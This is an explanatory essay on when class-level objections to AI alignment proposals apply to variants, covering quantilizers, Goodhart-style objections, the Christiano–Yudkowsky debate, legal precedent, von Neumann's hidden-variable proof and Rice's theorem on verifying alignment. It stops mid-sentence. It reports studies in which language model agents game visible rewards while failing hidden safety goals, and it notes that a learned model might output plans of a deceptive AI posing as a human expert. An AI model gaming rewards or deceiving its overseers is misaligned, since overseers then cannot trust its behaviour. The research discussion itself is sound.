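# Misapplied Class-Level Objections to AI Alignment Proposals

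## What a class-level objection is, and how it can miss its target

An alignment proposal describes a method for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Proposals come in families because researchers borrow from and patch one another's work. One family trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, another has two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and another limits how hard a system pushes towards its goal. Proposals in a family share a central idea and tend to share its weak points, so once a few have failed in the same way, critics can reuse the same argument against the next. A *class-level objection* is an argument that every proposal of a certain kind fails for a reason supposedly common to that kind. It misses its target when a critic applies it to a variant (a similar proposal with some stated difference) and that difference removes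 the flaw.

Critics have decent reasons for keeping standard replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected many of them in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a well-known, long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), built by anything like current methods, would kill everyone. He explains in the preamble that people arrive with different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and that each wants a different point answered first. Anyone in that position will start to keep answers ready. Several of the answers target whole approaches. Item 16 holds that training a system hard on an exact objective does not instill that objective in the system. Yudkowsky judges this sufficient "to trash entire categories of naive alignment proposals", specifically those that assume such training yields a system perfectly aligned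 with the objective. A reader who forgets that qualification could use the item against any proposal that involves training, including those that don't make this assumption.

### The inference and the missing question

Stripped down, the reasoning runs:

1. Proposals of kind K fail because of flaw F.
2. This proposal is of kind K.
3. So it fails.

If every possible member of K has flaw F, the conclusion follows. Usually, though, the critic knows only that the members examined so far failed because of F, and nobody has checked whether F arises in this proposal. A proposal can resemble the other members of K closely enough to belong to it, yet lack the mechanism that causes F.

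An objection's *condition* is the assumption that must be true of a proposal for the flaw to arise. A variant *escapes* the objection when that assumption is false of it. Checking whether a variant escapes means writing down the condition and comparing it with the variant's design.

### A maximiser at a railway junction

One objection is that an AI will find extreme, harmful actions if it maximises an imperfect score, meaning a number the designers use to stand in for what they want. Jessica Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) gives the standard example of a paperclip factory. The factory's output tends to go along with its usefulness to the owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is probably quite bad for the owner. People often call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises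 for it.

The objection has evidence behind it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a learning system raised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier language models in text versions of small test worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. In several of the worlds, the models earned high visible reward while failing the hidden goal, without any training on the task. Reinforcement learning did not fix this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which settled on locally rewarding strategies before they found the safe one.

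Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, state the objection mathematically and illustrate it with a small example. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are approaching. People would most like both trains to go straight on. Turning one train wastes time, and turning both causes a crash. The agent's score matches human values on three of the four settings but wrongly rates the crash highest, so an agent that maximises this score crashes the trains every time. Cross and colleagues also prove that in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, an error about a single state can be enough to cause catastrophe.

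The proof depends on Cross and colleagues' definition of an "optimizer" as a process that puts more of its probability on the top-scoring states as its power grows, until practically all of it is there. So the objection applies only if the score is wrong somewhere near the top and the agent pursues the highest score however odd the actions required.

### How a quantilizer escapes

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the higher-scoring actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from an ordinary distribution of actions, such as those a human operator might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from them in their ordinary proportions. With q = 1 it imitates the operator. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes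 a maximiser over the actions the operator might conceivably take.

The safety argument takes a few lines. Write D(a) for the probability that the ordinary distribution gives to action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have ordinary probabilities that add up to q. To make them add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q. Actions below the cut get zero, and an action that straddles the cut gets something in between. So for every action

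Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with c(a) never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the ordinary distribution.

The last line doesn't contain the score, so the bound holds however wrong the score is, even if the designers don't know where the errors are. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an action chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

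Suppose a human dispatcher at the junction sends both trains straight half the time, turns one of them needlessly the other half, and crashes them once in a million decisions. The first two columns of numbers are from Cross and colleagues, and the rest follows from these assumed rates.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's score | Dispatcher | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
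| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 99.999% | 0% |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | about 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 100% |

The quantilizer uses the same faulty score as the maximiser. On an ordinary day it runs the junction better than the dispatcher does, and although it crashes ten times as often as the dispatcher, crashes are still very rare. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a simpler example, a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even if the person picking cannot tell which one is bad.

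A quantilizer with a fixed q therefore does not meet the condition, and the objection in its usual form does not apply to it. Cross and colleagues name quantilizers as the sort of design their results favour. A critic who rejects a quantilizer because "AIs that chase a score find extreme actions" commits a *false dismissal*, which means rejecting a proposal by an objection whose condition the proposal does not meet. The dismissal is false even if the quantilizer later turns out to be useless, because the critic's reason does not apply to it.

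The usual objection to satisficers fails against quantilizers in a similar way. A satisficer is an agent that settles for any action above some threshold, and the objection is that it might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would clear the threshold easily. Quantilization is a formal version of satisficing, but as MIRI points out, building a maximiser is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If human operators almost never hand their work to a maximiser, the same bound implies that the quantilizer will almost never do so either.

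Some cautious-looking designs are still exposed to the objection. One example is an agent that maximises a blend of its score and a bonus for resembling human behaviour, which belongs to the same family as the quantilizer. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) observes that such an agent tends to choose one fixed action, and that when there are very many possible actions, any one of them has a tiny ordinary probability. The ratio Q(a)/D(a) then has no useful upper bound, and the chosen action may carry all the hidden harm.

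### What the escape costs

A variant usually has to give something up or make a new assumption to escape the objection.

A quantilizer gives up power to limit harm. Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that to the extent a quantilizer is more capable than the ordinary distribution it draws on, it is also more dangerous. Finding an action in the top tenth takes about ten draws, and the bound on harm loosens tenfold. Finding one in the top millionth takes about a million draws, and the bound loosens a millionfold. At the junction, that last setting leaves only the crash in the top fraction, so the quantilizer picks it every time. This is why Demski and Garrabrant worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. Yudkowsky separately objects that systems that are safe because they are weak do nothing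 to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. That objection applies only to systems that are weak in this way, and a quantilizer confined to roughly human actions may well be one.

The guarantee also relies on a new assumption, that c(a) is never negative, which means an action may be far worse than its score suggests but cannot be better. If ordinary actions often do great unscored good as well as great unscored harm, and the two roughly cancel, a quantilizer might keep the actions that do harm and drop those that do good. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee still holds if the hidden good is bounded. If hidden good and hidden harm are both unbounded, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

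### What the escape leaves standing

A *remaining objection* is a different flaw that may still defeat a variant that avoids the standard one. Quantilizers have at least two such flaws.

The first concerns the ordinary distribution. The bound multiplies its risk by 1/q, so the bound is useful only if that risk is small, and nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions by hand. The obvious substitute is a model trained to predict what people do, but Jermyn doubts that it is safe enough. Asked for the plans of a good and very capable person, such a model might produce the plans of someone who only thinks of themselves as good. The less likely the outputs one samples, the greater the chance of getting something no human would have written, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. In the railway case, if a model of the dispatcher put the crash at one in a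 thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer would crash once in a hundred decisions, even though the bound still held.

Work on a related technique strengthens this worry. Developers commonly train language models with a penalty for straying from a base model that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that when the base is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy rather than the policy itself, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. The theorem does not directly apply to quantilizers, because they use a quantile cut-off instead of a penalty. But it depends on the difference between trusted behaviour and a prediction of it, and a quantilizer built on a learned model would have that difference too.

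A cruder relative of quantilizing, already in use, draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer can come up more than N times as often as it would in a single draw, so N corresponds to 1/q in quantilizing. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this method as open to gaming when the score is accurate only on typical answers. When N is large, the bound gives little protection against this.

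The other remaining objection concerns repeated use. The bound covers one decision, and it also covers the total if the harms of separate decisions add up. It can fail when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose a disaster happens only if ten independent decisions in a row all fall in the top-scoring tenth. An ordinary operator would cause it once in ten billion runs, but an agent that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1 would cause it every time. Treating the whole run as a single action and quantilizing over complete plans restores the bound, but it spreads the agent's small amount of extra optimisation over all ten decisions.

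### Refuting an objection is not vindicating a proposal

Showing that an objection's condition is false for a proposal only returns the proposal to where it stood before the objection. To show that the proposal works, its proposer must also show that it is useful and that no other flaw makes it fail. The bound on a quantilizer's harm establishes neither.

Carey tested quantilizers that had learned from human play on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, when its real job was to stay up and move. Carey compared the quantilizers with agents trained to maximise the score and with plain imitators. In all three tasks, the maximisers gamed the score and the quantilizers beat them, much as the answer to the standard objection would lead us to hope.

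The quantilizers did clearly better than plain imitation, which ignores the score, only in the hopping task, and only at the strictest setting, q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three tasks where the theoretical guarantee applied.

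## When an objection carries over to a variant

It is hard to show that every proposal of some kind K fails. People who propose a research direction usually make the much weaker claim that some version of K can work, and a critic who denies this has to hold that no version can.

### What a critic of a research direction has to show

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point against Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*. His thirteenth disagreement is that Yudkowsky treats a technique's failure to solve a problem immediately as a reason for pessimism about whether research on it will help. Christiano's example is the use of interpretability tools (methods for working out what a neural network is computing) during training. Yudkowsky objects to particular ways of doing this, but the researchers will get to choose the details, and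 they will presumably try to choose ones that avoid the objection.

In logic, "some version works" is an existentially quantified claim, and Christiano writes that critics need to "engage with the existential quantifier". They must either address at least the strongest existing versions or make a different kind of argument. Those who address these versions must still ask whether their objection will stay hard to overcome as people learn more.

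Christiano also sees a double standard. Yudkowsky readily accepts that future AI systems will find some way to cause trouble, even though nobody can yet say how, but he does not give future humans the same credit for finding solutions. Christiano thinks the two cases differ in degree, and that Yudkowsky overestimates the difference. This seems fair, although a system much cleverer than its designers might have a very large advantage.

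None of this makes it wrong to write a list like *AGI Ruin*. Christiano allows that the list may not have been meant to engage with the most serious hopes for alignment, but he thinks it is important for anyone who wants to estimate the chance of disaster to do so.

On its own, though, Christiano's argument would protect almost any proposal. "Some future version of K will work" is nearly impossible to refute, because after each failure its defender can say that nobody has found the right details yet. The claim needs a probability before it can help anyone decide what to work on. Suppose a proposer thinks there is a 50% chance that some buildable version lacks the flaw, a 40% chance that researchers would find such a version in time if there is one, and a 30% chance that nothing else would defeat it. Multiplying these gives 6%, which might justify a cheap research project but would not justify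 relying on the result for a powerful system. A critic can also dispute any of the three estimates.

Christiano seems to accept this. In the same essay, he agrees with Yudkowsky that no current plan has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification, and he criticizes Yudkowsky's pessimism about interpretability mostly for being overconfident. He also points out that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that only one has to come true. Ten independent 6% chances would give about a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. But proposals from one family are rarely independent. If all ten share the assumption that produces the flaw, they will fail together, and the total stays near 6%. A sound class-level objection therefore matters a great deal when estimating the chance that at least one proposal will work.

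### Flaws in the definition and flaws in the build

Some objections apply to every variant because they follow from the property that defines the class. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings, because any machine that puts out more energy than it takes in violates the conservation of energy, whatever its design.

Other objections arise from how people happened to build earlier proposals in the class. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Christiano does not consider this much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. One small group failed at one way of defining it, and a proposal that doesn't rely on such a formula won't necessarily have the same problem.

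Christiano has a class-level objection of his own, which shows how careful wording separates the two kinds. He writes that there is probably no physically implemented reward function (the rule that computes the score in training) that we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. Because he specifies "arbitrarily smart" and "as hard as possible", the objection covers nearly any function a designer could come up with. He adds that he is most optimistic about approaches in which the reward function gets smarter in parallel with the agent. Those approaches still train an AI on a reward, so someone who remembered only that "training on a reward fails" would reject them too.

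An assumption is hard to classify when every earlier member of the class shared it, because everyone came to think of it as part of the definition. One way to check whether it really is would be to try describing a member without it. If the description makes sense, and people would still put the proposal in the class, the assumption came from how the earlier members were built.

### A test in five steps

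The previous section discussed the objection that an agent which maximises an imperfect score will find extreme, harmful actions. We can test whether it carries over to a proposal of the kind Christiano favours, in which the score improves as the agent does.

1. **Name the flaw.** "It's another reward scheme" names a family. The flaw is that the agent finds actions which score well and do harm.
2. **Find the condition.** Work out what must be true for the flaw to arise, if possible by building a small example that has the flaw and removing assumptions until it disappears. Here the score must be badly wrong about some action within the agent's reach, and the agent must push hard enough to find that action.
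3. **Check the variant.** The score will always be wrong about something. The relevant question is whether, at each stage of training, it is badly wrong about anything that the agent of that stage could find. If it isn't, the variant escapes.
4. **Price the escape.** The score now has to keep pace with the agent throughout. If it falls behind even once, the condition becomes true again.
5. **Look for the flaw in a new place.** Something has to improve the score. If a second AI does that job, and its designers trained it to maximise a fixed measure of how good a score looks, then the original objection applies to the second AI.

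A critic who works through these steps will end up with one of four results.

| Outcome | What the critic finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The objection applies | The variant really is different, but the condition is still true of it | More people rate each answer, which shrinks the errors in the score but leaves some within the agent's reach |
| The objection is escaped | The condition is false, and the same flaw doesn't arise anywhere else | The score keeps pace, and whatever improves it does not itself maximise a faulty score |
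| The flaw has moved | The condition is false of the original part and true of another part that the variant relies on | A second AI improves the score by maximising a fixed measure |
| Only the label has changed | Described in plain words, the variant works just as its predecessors did | The designers rename the score a "guidance signal", and the agent still picks whatever rates highest |

In the example with the second AI, the flaw that the proposer set out to remove has come back in another part of the system. This differs from a remaining objection, such as the quantilizer's need for a safe distribution of actions. Proposers are likely to miss a flaw that has moved, since they have looked hard at the original part and found it sound.

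Steps 2 and 5 take the most work, and a critic can get them wrong by making the condition so broad that good variants fail the test or so narrow that a trivial change seems to avoid the objection.

### How judges do it

Judges in common-law systems do much the same when they *distinguish* a precedent. An earlier decision binds later courts when the facts are the same in all relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example. A trustee wrongfully gives away property that he holds for somebody else. The court orders the recipient to return it because she received trust property, in breach of trust, and didn't pay for it. In a later case, all three facts are present, but the recipient has also relied on the gift, for instance by using it as security for a loan. The later court may distinguish the first case and let her keep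 the property.

The court's new ruling must meet two formal constraints. It must keep the three original factors and add to them, and it must still support the result of the old case. The first recipient would still lose under the narrower rule because she had not relied on the gift to her disadvantage.

People who propose variants could also use the second constraint. Their explanation of why a variant avoids an objection shouldn't imply that the earlier proposals avoid it too. Suppose a team says its system won't learn to flatter its raters because the raters are experts. If the earlier systems also had expert raters and learned to flatter them anyway, the team hasn't found what went wrong.

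Lawyers also have trouble deciding how widely a ruling applies. In one famous case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The ruling might cover only beverages, all consumables, or any article that can injure people if its maker is negligent. Lawyers look to the court's reasoning to decide which. Similarly, when an assistant trained on human ratings turns out badly, the failure might be evidence against hurried raters, against human ratings, or against training in general, and we can tell which only by knowing why it failed.

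The parallel with legal precedent has limits. Later courts must follow a precedent even if the earlier court got the law wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls practical authority. A failed proposal can only supply evidence. Judges also have some freedom to decide which differences matter, since their decision helps to make the law. Researchers don't have this freedom, because a difference matters only if it stops the mechanism that caused the failure. And a judge may make an exception to a rule that covers the case, while a theorem's conclusion holds for every proposal that meets its assumptions.

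### Arguing from the name of the class

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton studied the underlying inference outside the courtroom. In *Arguing from Definition to Verbal Classification*, Walton (2008) defines an argument from verbal classification as one that concludes that a thing has some property because it belongs to a category of things that have the property. For example, Flipper is a dolphin and dolphins are mammals, so Flipper is a mammal. Walton treats such arguments as defeasible, meaning they are generally reasonable, but a good counter-argument or the right critical question can defeat them.

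On this view, a critic may raise a class-level objection but is wrong to maintain it after someone has asked a critical question and received no answer. The main questions are whether the thing belongs to the category and whether belonging to it implies having the property. In Flipper's case, both answers are known from biology. With alignment proposals, membership is usually easy to establish, but it is less clear whether membership implies the flaw. The legal method requires more of the person defending the variant, who must identify a difference and propose a narrower rule, whereas anyone can challenge a classification by asking a critical question.

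Proposers sometimes attack the membership premise instead by saying that their proposal isn't "really" a K, but this can be beside the point, as Walton's main example shows. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the sun, be roughly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto failed the last requirement and became a dwarf planet. An earlier draft of the definition omitted that requirement and would have kept Pluto as a planet. Astronomers settled the question at a meeting where they cast 424 votes, but no result could have changed Pluto's mass or orbit. Similarly, if an objection depends on how a proposal works, taking the proposal out of the category doesn't answer it.

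Critics can misuse categories too. In *Reasoning from Classifications and Definitions*, Walton and Macagno (2008) describe speakers who redescribe an object until it fits a category, and others who define a category by its worst cases, such as by defining socialism as stealing from energetic people to support lazy ones. A critic who defined learning from human ratings as "teaching a system to flatter its raters" would be applying the objection to every future variant before examining it.

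Logicians call the general mistake *secundum quid*, Latin for "in a certain respect". The mistake is to treat a claim that is true with a qualification as though it were true without one.

### The proof against hidden variables

In a well-documented case from physics, the objection was a mathematical theorem and the variant appeared twenty years later. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of results. Two electrons prepared in the same way can give different results in the same experiment, and some physicists wondered whether each result was determined by some further difference between the electrons, called a *hidden variable*. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a book containing what many readers took to be a proof that this was impossible. According to the review *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), the book strongly discouraged discussion of hidden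 variables for decades. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that gave the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

Von Neumann's proof assumes that for any two measurable quantities R and S, the average of R + S equals the average of R plus the average of S, even when no single experiment can measure R and S together. This assumption holds for every state in quantum mechanics, and von Neumann applied it to the hypothetical hidden states as well. In each hidden state, every quantity has one definite value, which is also its average, so the assumption requires the value of R + S to equal the value of R plus the value of S.

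They can't. An electron's spin along any direction, in suitable units, always comes out as +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics represents the spins along two perpendicular directions x and y by operators, σx and σy. Each of these has a square equal to 1, and reversing the order in which one multiplies them flips the sign, so that σxσy = −σyσx. Therefore

(σx + σy)² = σx² + σy² + σxσy + σyσx = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2,

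and a measurement of the sum must give +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. So if the values have to add, no hidden state can exist.

The physicist John Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, answered with a small hidden-variable scheme for the spin of one particle. Each particle carries a number λ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −½ and ½, and λ together with the quantum state settles the result of every possible spin measurement. For an electron prepared with spin +1 along x, and with the axes suitably chosen, Bell's formula gives these results:

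| λ | Share of electrons | Spin along x | Spin along y | Sum, measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | +1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | +1 | −1 | +1.41 |
| −0.5 to −0.354 | 14.6% | +1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Average over all λ | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The averages add up, 1 + 0 = 1, and they match the quantum predictions. But the two spins don't add up to the last column for any of the three kinds of electron. Bell explained why nobody should expect them to. Measuring the spin along x, the spin along y, and their sum takes a magnet pointed in a different direction for each, so a physicist can make only one of these measurements on a given electron at a time. Hidden states have to reproduce the quantum averages when one averages over them, but no individual state has to obey the rule.

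The philosopher Grete Hermann had made the same criticism in 1935, but Bell didn't know of it. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) goes through her argument. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with the rule about averages. The rule follows from the quantum formula for a whole group of particles in the same state. If some new feature picked out a smaller group of these particles, the formula would no longer guarantee the rule for that group. Assuming that the rule still holds there means assuming that no such feature affects the results. Von Neumann had set out to prove this, so his proof is circular.

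Hermann also considered a defense of von Neumann that takes it as an axiom that every physical quantity corresponds to a quantum operator. She replied that there would have to be a compelling physical reason for all future discoveries to fit the same axioms, and asked how anyone could find one. She did not think the formalism's success so far was enough. Her objection is close to Christiano's complaint, though she was writing about physics almost ninety years earlier.

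### How Bohm's theory escapes, and what it pays

In Bohm's theory a particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. Measuring its spin means sending it through a magnet and seeing which way it comes out. That depends on the wave, the particle's starting position and the direction of the magnet, so the result isn't a property the particle already had. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, retells Bohm's example of a particle in an empty box. According to the theory the particle is at rest, although quantum mechanics assigns it a high energy. Measuring its momentum changes the wave, which sets the particle moving, and the experimenter records a momentum the particle didn't have before. Results produced this way need not add up across different experiments, so Bohm's theory doesn't satisfy the condition of von Neumann's proof.

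Bohm apparently didn't quite see why his variant escaped the proof. Bell found Bohm's analysis of the proof lacking in clarity "or else accuracy", because it seemed to imply that hidden variables are needed in the measuring apparatus as well as in the particle. The scheme in the table has them only in the particle and still escapes the proof. Bell adds that if the rule about averages did hold for hidden states, hidden variables would be no use wherever they were put. A proposer can evidently build a variant that escapes an objection while being wrong about which condition lets it escape.

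Bohm's theory has a serious drawback. When two particles have interacted, the path of one generally depends on the magnets that act on the other, however far away they are. Physicists call this nonlocality, and Bell thought Einstein would have liked this solution least. Bell suggested looking for a new impossibility proof that replaced von Neumann's arbitrary rule with some condition of locality, and in a note at the end of the paper he reported that he had found one. This result is now known as Bell's theorem. *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) explains that the theorem excludes local hidden-variable theories that satisfy Bell's assumptions, and that the experiments confirming the quantum predictions do not by themselves rule out hidden variables or determinism. Any theory that escapes von Neumann's proof in Bohm's way must therefore accept a similar nonlocality or give up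 another of Bell's assumptions.

Before Bell, Jauch and Piron (1963) tried to repair von Neumann's objection by weakening its condition. In *Can Hidden Variables be Excluded in Quantum Mechanics?*, they replaced his rule about averages with one borrowed from logic: if *a* and *b* are each certain to be true in a given state, then "*a* and *b*" is certain too. Bell replied that *a* and *b* stand for the results of measurements with differently oriented magnets, so the logical "and" doesn't carry over, and only the averages have to follow the rule.

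The mathematician Andrew Gleason's work led to a much better version. It requires averages to add only for quantities that one experiment can measure together, and it still excludes hidden states for any system more complicated than a single spin of the kind in the table. Bell found that this version also depends on a condition, this time an unstated one, that a measurement gives the same result whatever else the experimenter measures alongside it. The argument therefore doesn't exclude a theory in which the result depends on the whole arrangement of the apparatus.

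### Who overreached?

Most physicists came to regard von Neumann's proof as a blunder, and Bell later called it silly. Bub thinks they misread von Neumann. Von Neumann notes in his book that physicists find an electron's energy from the light it emits, not by measuring its position and momentum and adding up two contributions, so he could hardly have overlooked that single values need not add. Bub takes the rule about averages to be a definition. When nobody can measure R and S together, "R + S" means the quantity whose average is always the sum of their averages. On this reading, the sum in the top row of the table is 2, and the last column shows some other quantity. Von Neumann would then have proved only that a hidden-variable theory can't treat the measured quantities of quantum mechanics as properties that particles already have. Bohm's theory doesn't treat them that way, so it isn't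 a counterexample to the proof.

Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, supports this with von Neumann's own wording. In the introduction to his book, von Neumann writes that hidden variables will "hardly be possible in a satisfactory way", and he later calls it an exaggeration to claim that causality is finished. Dieks also disputes the usual history, in which leading physicists of the 1950s dismissed Bohm by citing the theorem. According to Dieks, they objected that measurements in Bohm's theory generally fail to reveal the properties particles have, which is roughly what von Neumann's result would lead one to expect.

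Mermin and Schack answer that the book contains another way to define the sum, by adding the two operators. Under that definition, the rule about averages is a real constraint on hidden states, and it can be dropped without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann considered giving up only the link between quantities and operators. On their reading, that is why he wrongly concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for another description to be possible.

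Mermin and Schack seem to be right about the logic. The table uses the ordinary operators and gets every average right, and its hidden states exist. Bub and Dieks are right that von Neumann stated his assumptions and said that his conclusion depended on them, which many critics don't do. But he also wrote that there was at present no reason and no excuse to go on talking about causality in nature, and a reader could reasonably take that as a general ban. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) takes a position somewhere in between, concluding that the theorem is correct and not circular, but that von Neumann was wrong to interpret it as showing that there can be no hidden variables.

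Everyone in this dispute agrees that von Neumann's proof does not rule out Bohm's theory. They disagree about whether von Neumann or his readers overlooked the proof's condition, but at least some readers did. In 1963, eleven years after Bohm's theory appeared, Jauch and Piron still described the proof as an "early and rather decisive answer" to the question of whether hidden variables exist.

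## "Alignment cannot be verified": the undecidability objection and systems built to be checkable

Some critics of AI alignment also rely on an impossibility proof, an undisputed theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Roughly, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The critics argue that if being aligned is such a property, nobody can verify that an AI is aligned.

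### Rice's theorem

The theorem covers properties that depend on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One example is "returns the square of its input." The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than 100 lines," because that depends on how the program is written and can be checked by counting the lines.

The proof starts from the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, somebody could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

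Now suppose someone has a checker that always recognises squaring programs. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that does two things:

1. Run A on i and ignore the result.
2. Return the square of whatever number T was given.

If A stops, T goes on to step 2 and is a squaring program. If A runs forever, T never returns anything. The checker's answer for T would therefore tell us whether A stops, but no algorithm can determine that for every A and i, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works with almost any other behaviour in step 2.

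### From squaring numbers to harming people

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can recognise every harmful program. It describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program and then carries out an operation that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm only if that program halts, so an algorithm that could recognise every harmful program would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The paper concludes that nobody can compute a containment strategy that blocks a superintelligent machine when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise.

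To get from programs in general to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. They think this is unavoidable for a machine that takes in the state of the world and works on problems like epidemics and poverty. They discuss *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, but consider it too restricted to be useful here.

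Related arguments keep appearing. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Bistagne words the objection more carefully in a funding proposal, *Proving Computational Hardness of Verifying Alignment Desirata*, writing that "in the worst case" we can't verify that a "black box agent" will care about us forever. People who repeat the objection tend to drop "black box" and "in the worst case", though both qualifications matter.

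### Every program, or this one?

The objection depends on requiring a single procedure to give the right answer for every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, points out that engineers only need answers about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that, for halting, Turing's result leaves many individual programs predictable.

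This reply isn't enough on its own, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and only its input varies. If a fixed AI will run any program it receives and then do something harmful when that program finishes, no algorithm can predict what the AI will do on every input. CSER therefore adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines.

Designers may not have to go that far. An interpreter for a programming language can run any program, but if it has no network connection, we can easily prove that it never sends an email. Verification becomes a problem when a harmful action depends on the outcome of a computation with no step limit. Giving each subroutine a maximum number of steps solves this, since a checker can run the subroutine up to the limit and see the outcome.

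Rice's theorem also applies only to checkers that must always answer yes or no. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it does say yes or no. Programming languages with strict type systems already work like this. They reject some harmless programs so that they never accept one with certain kinds of error. The theorem doesn't rule out deploying only the systems such a checker approves, though a developer who did this would reject some good ones.

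Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such questions get in practice. A *busy beaver* is a very simple machine that, among all machines with the same number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case looks far harder, since one machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping. So it can be possible to prove what a particular program will do even when the general problem is undecidable, but everyone who tries may fail, even if the program is tiny.

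### Machines that always stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and argue that designers should therefore stop trying to verify arbitrary models after training and instead build systems that are checkable from the start. They make the same argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), an expanded version of the preprint.

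One way to do this is to start with a few components that have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so that anything built from them has the property too. In their worked example, the property is that a program eventually stops. A simple neural network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers is certain to stop.

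Doing the same for alignment is harder, because harmless parts can combine into something harmful. Melo and colleagues themselves give the example of a wrapper that translates a forbidden request into one that a well-behaved model will accept, then translates the model's answer back.

The other way is to take a system that always stops and check its outputs. Suppose the input is always L bits long, and a *judge function* J(i, o) returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if it isn't. There are 2^L possible inputs, so a checker can run the system on each one, apply J to each output, and approve the system if J always returns 1. This takes finite time, so it is decidable whether all the system's outputs are acceptable.

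Melo and colleagues also have a much cheaper method, which is to filter the outputs. If M is the original model, the filtered system F works as follows:

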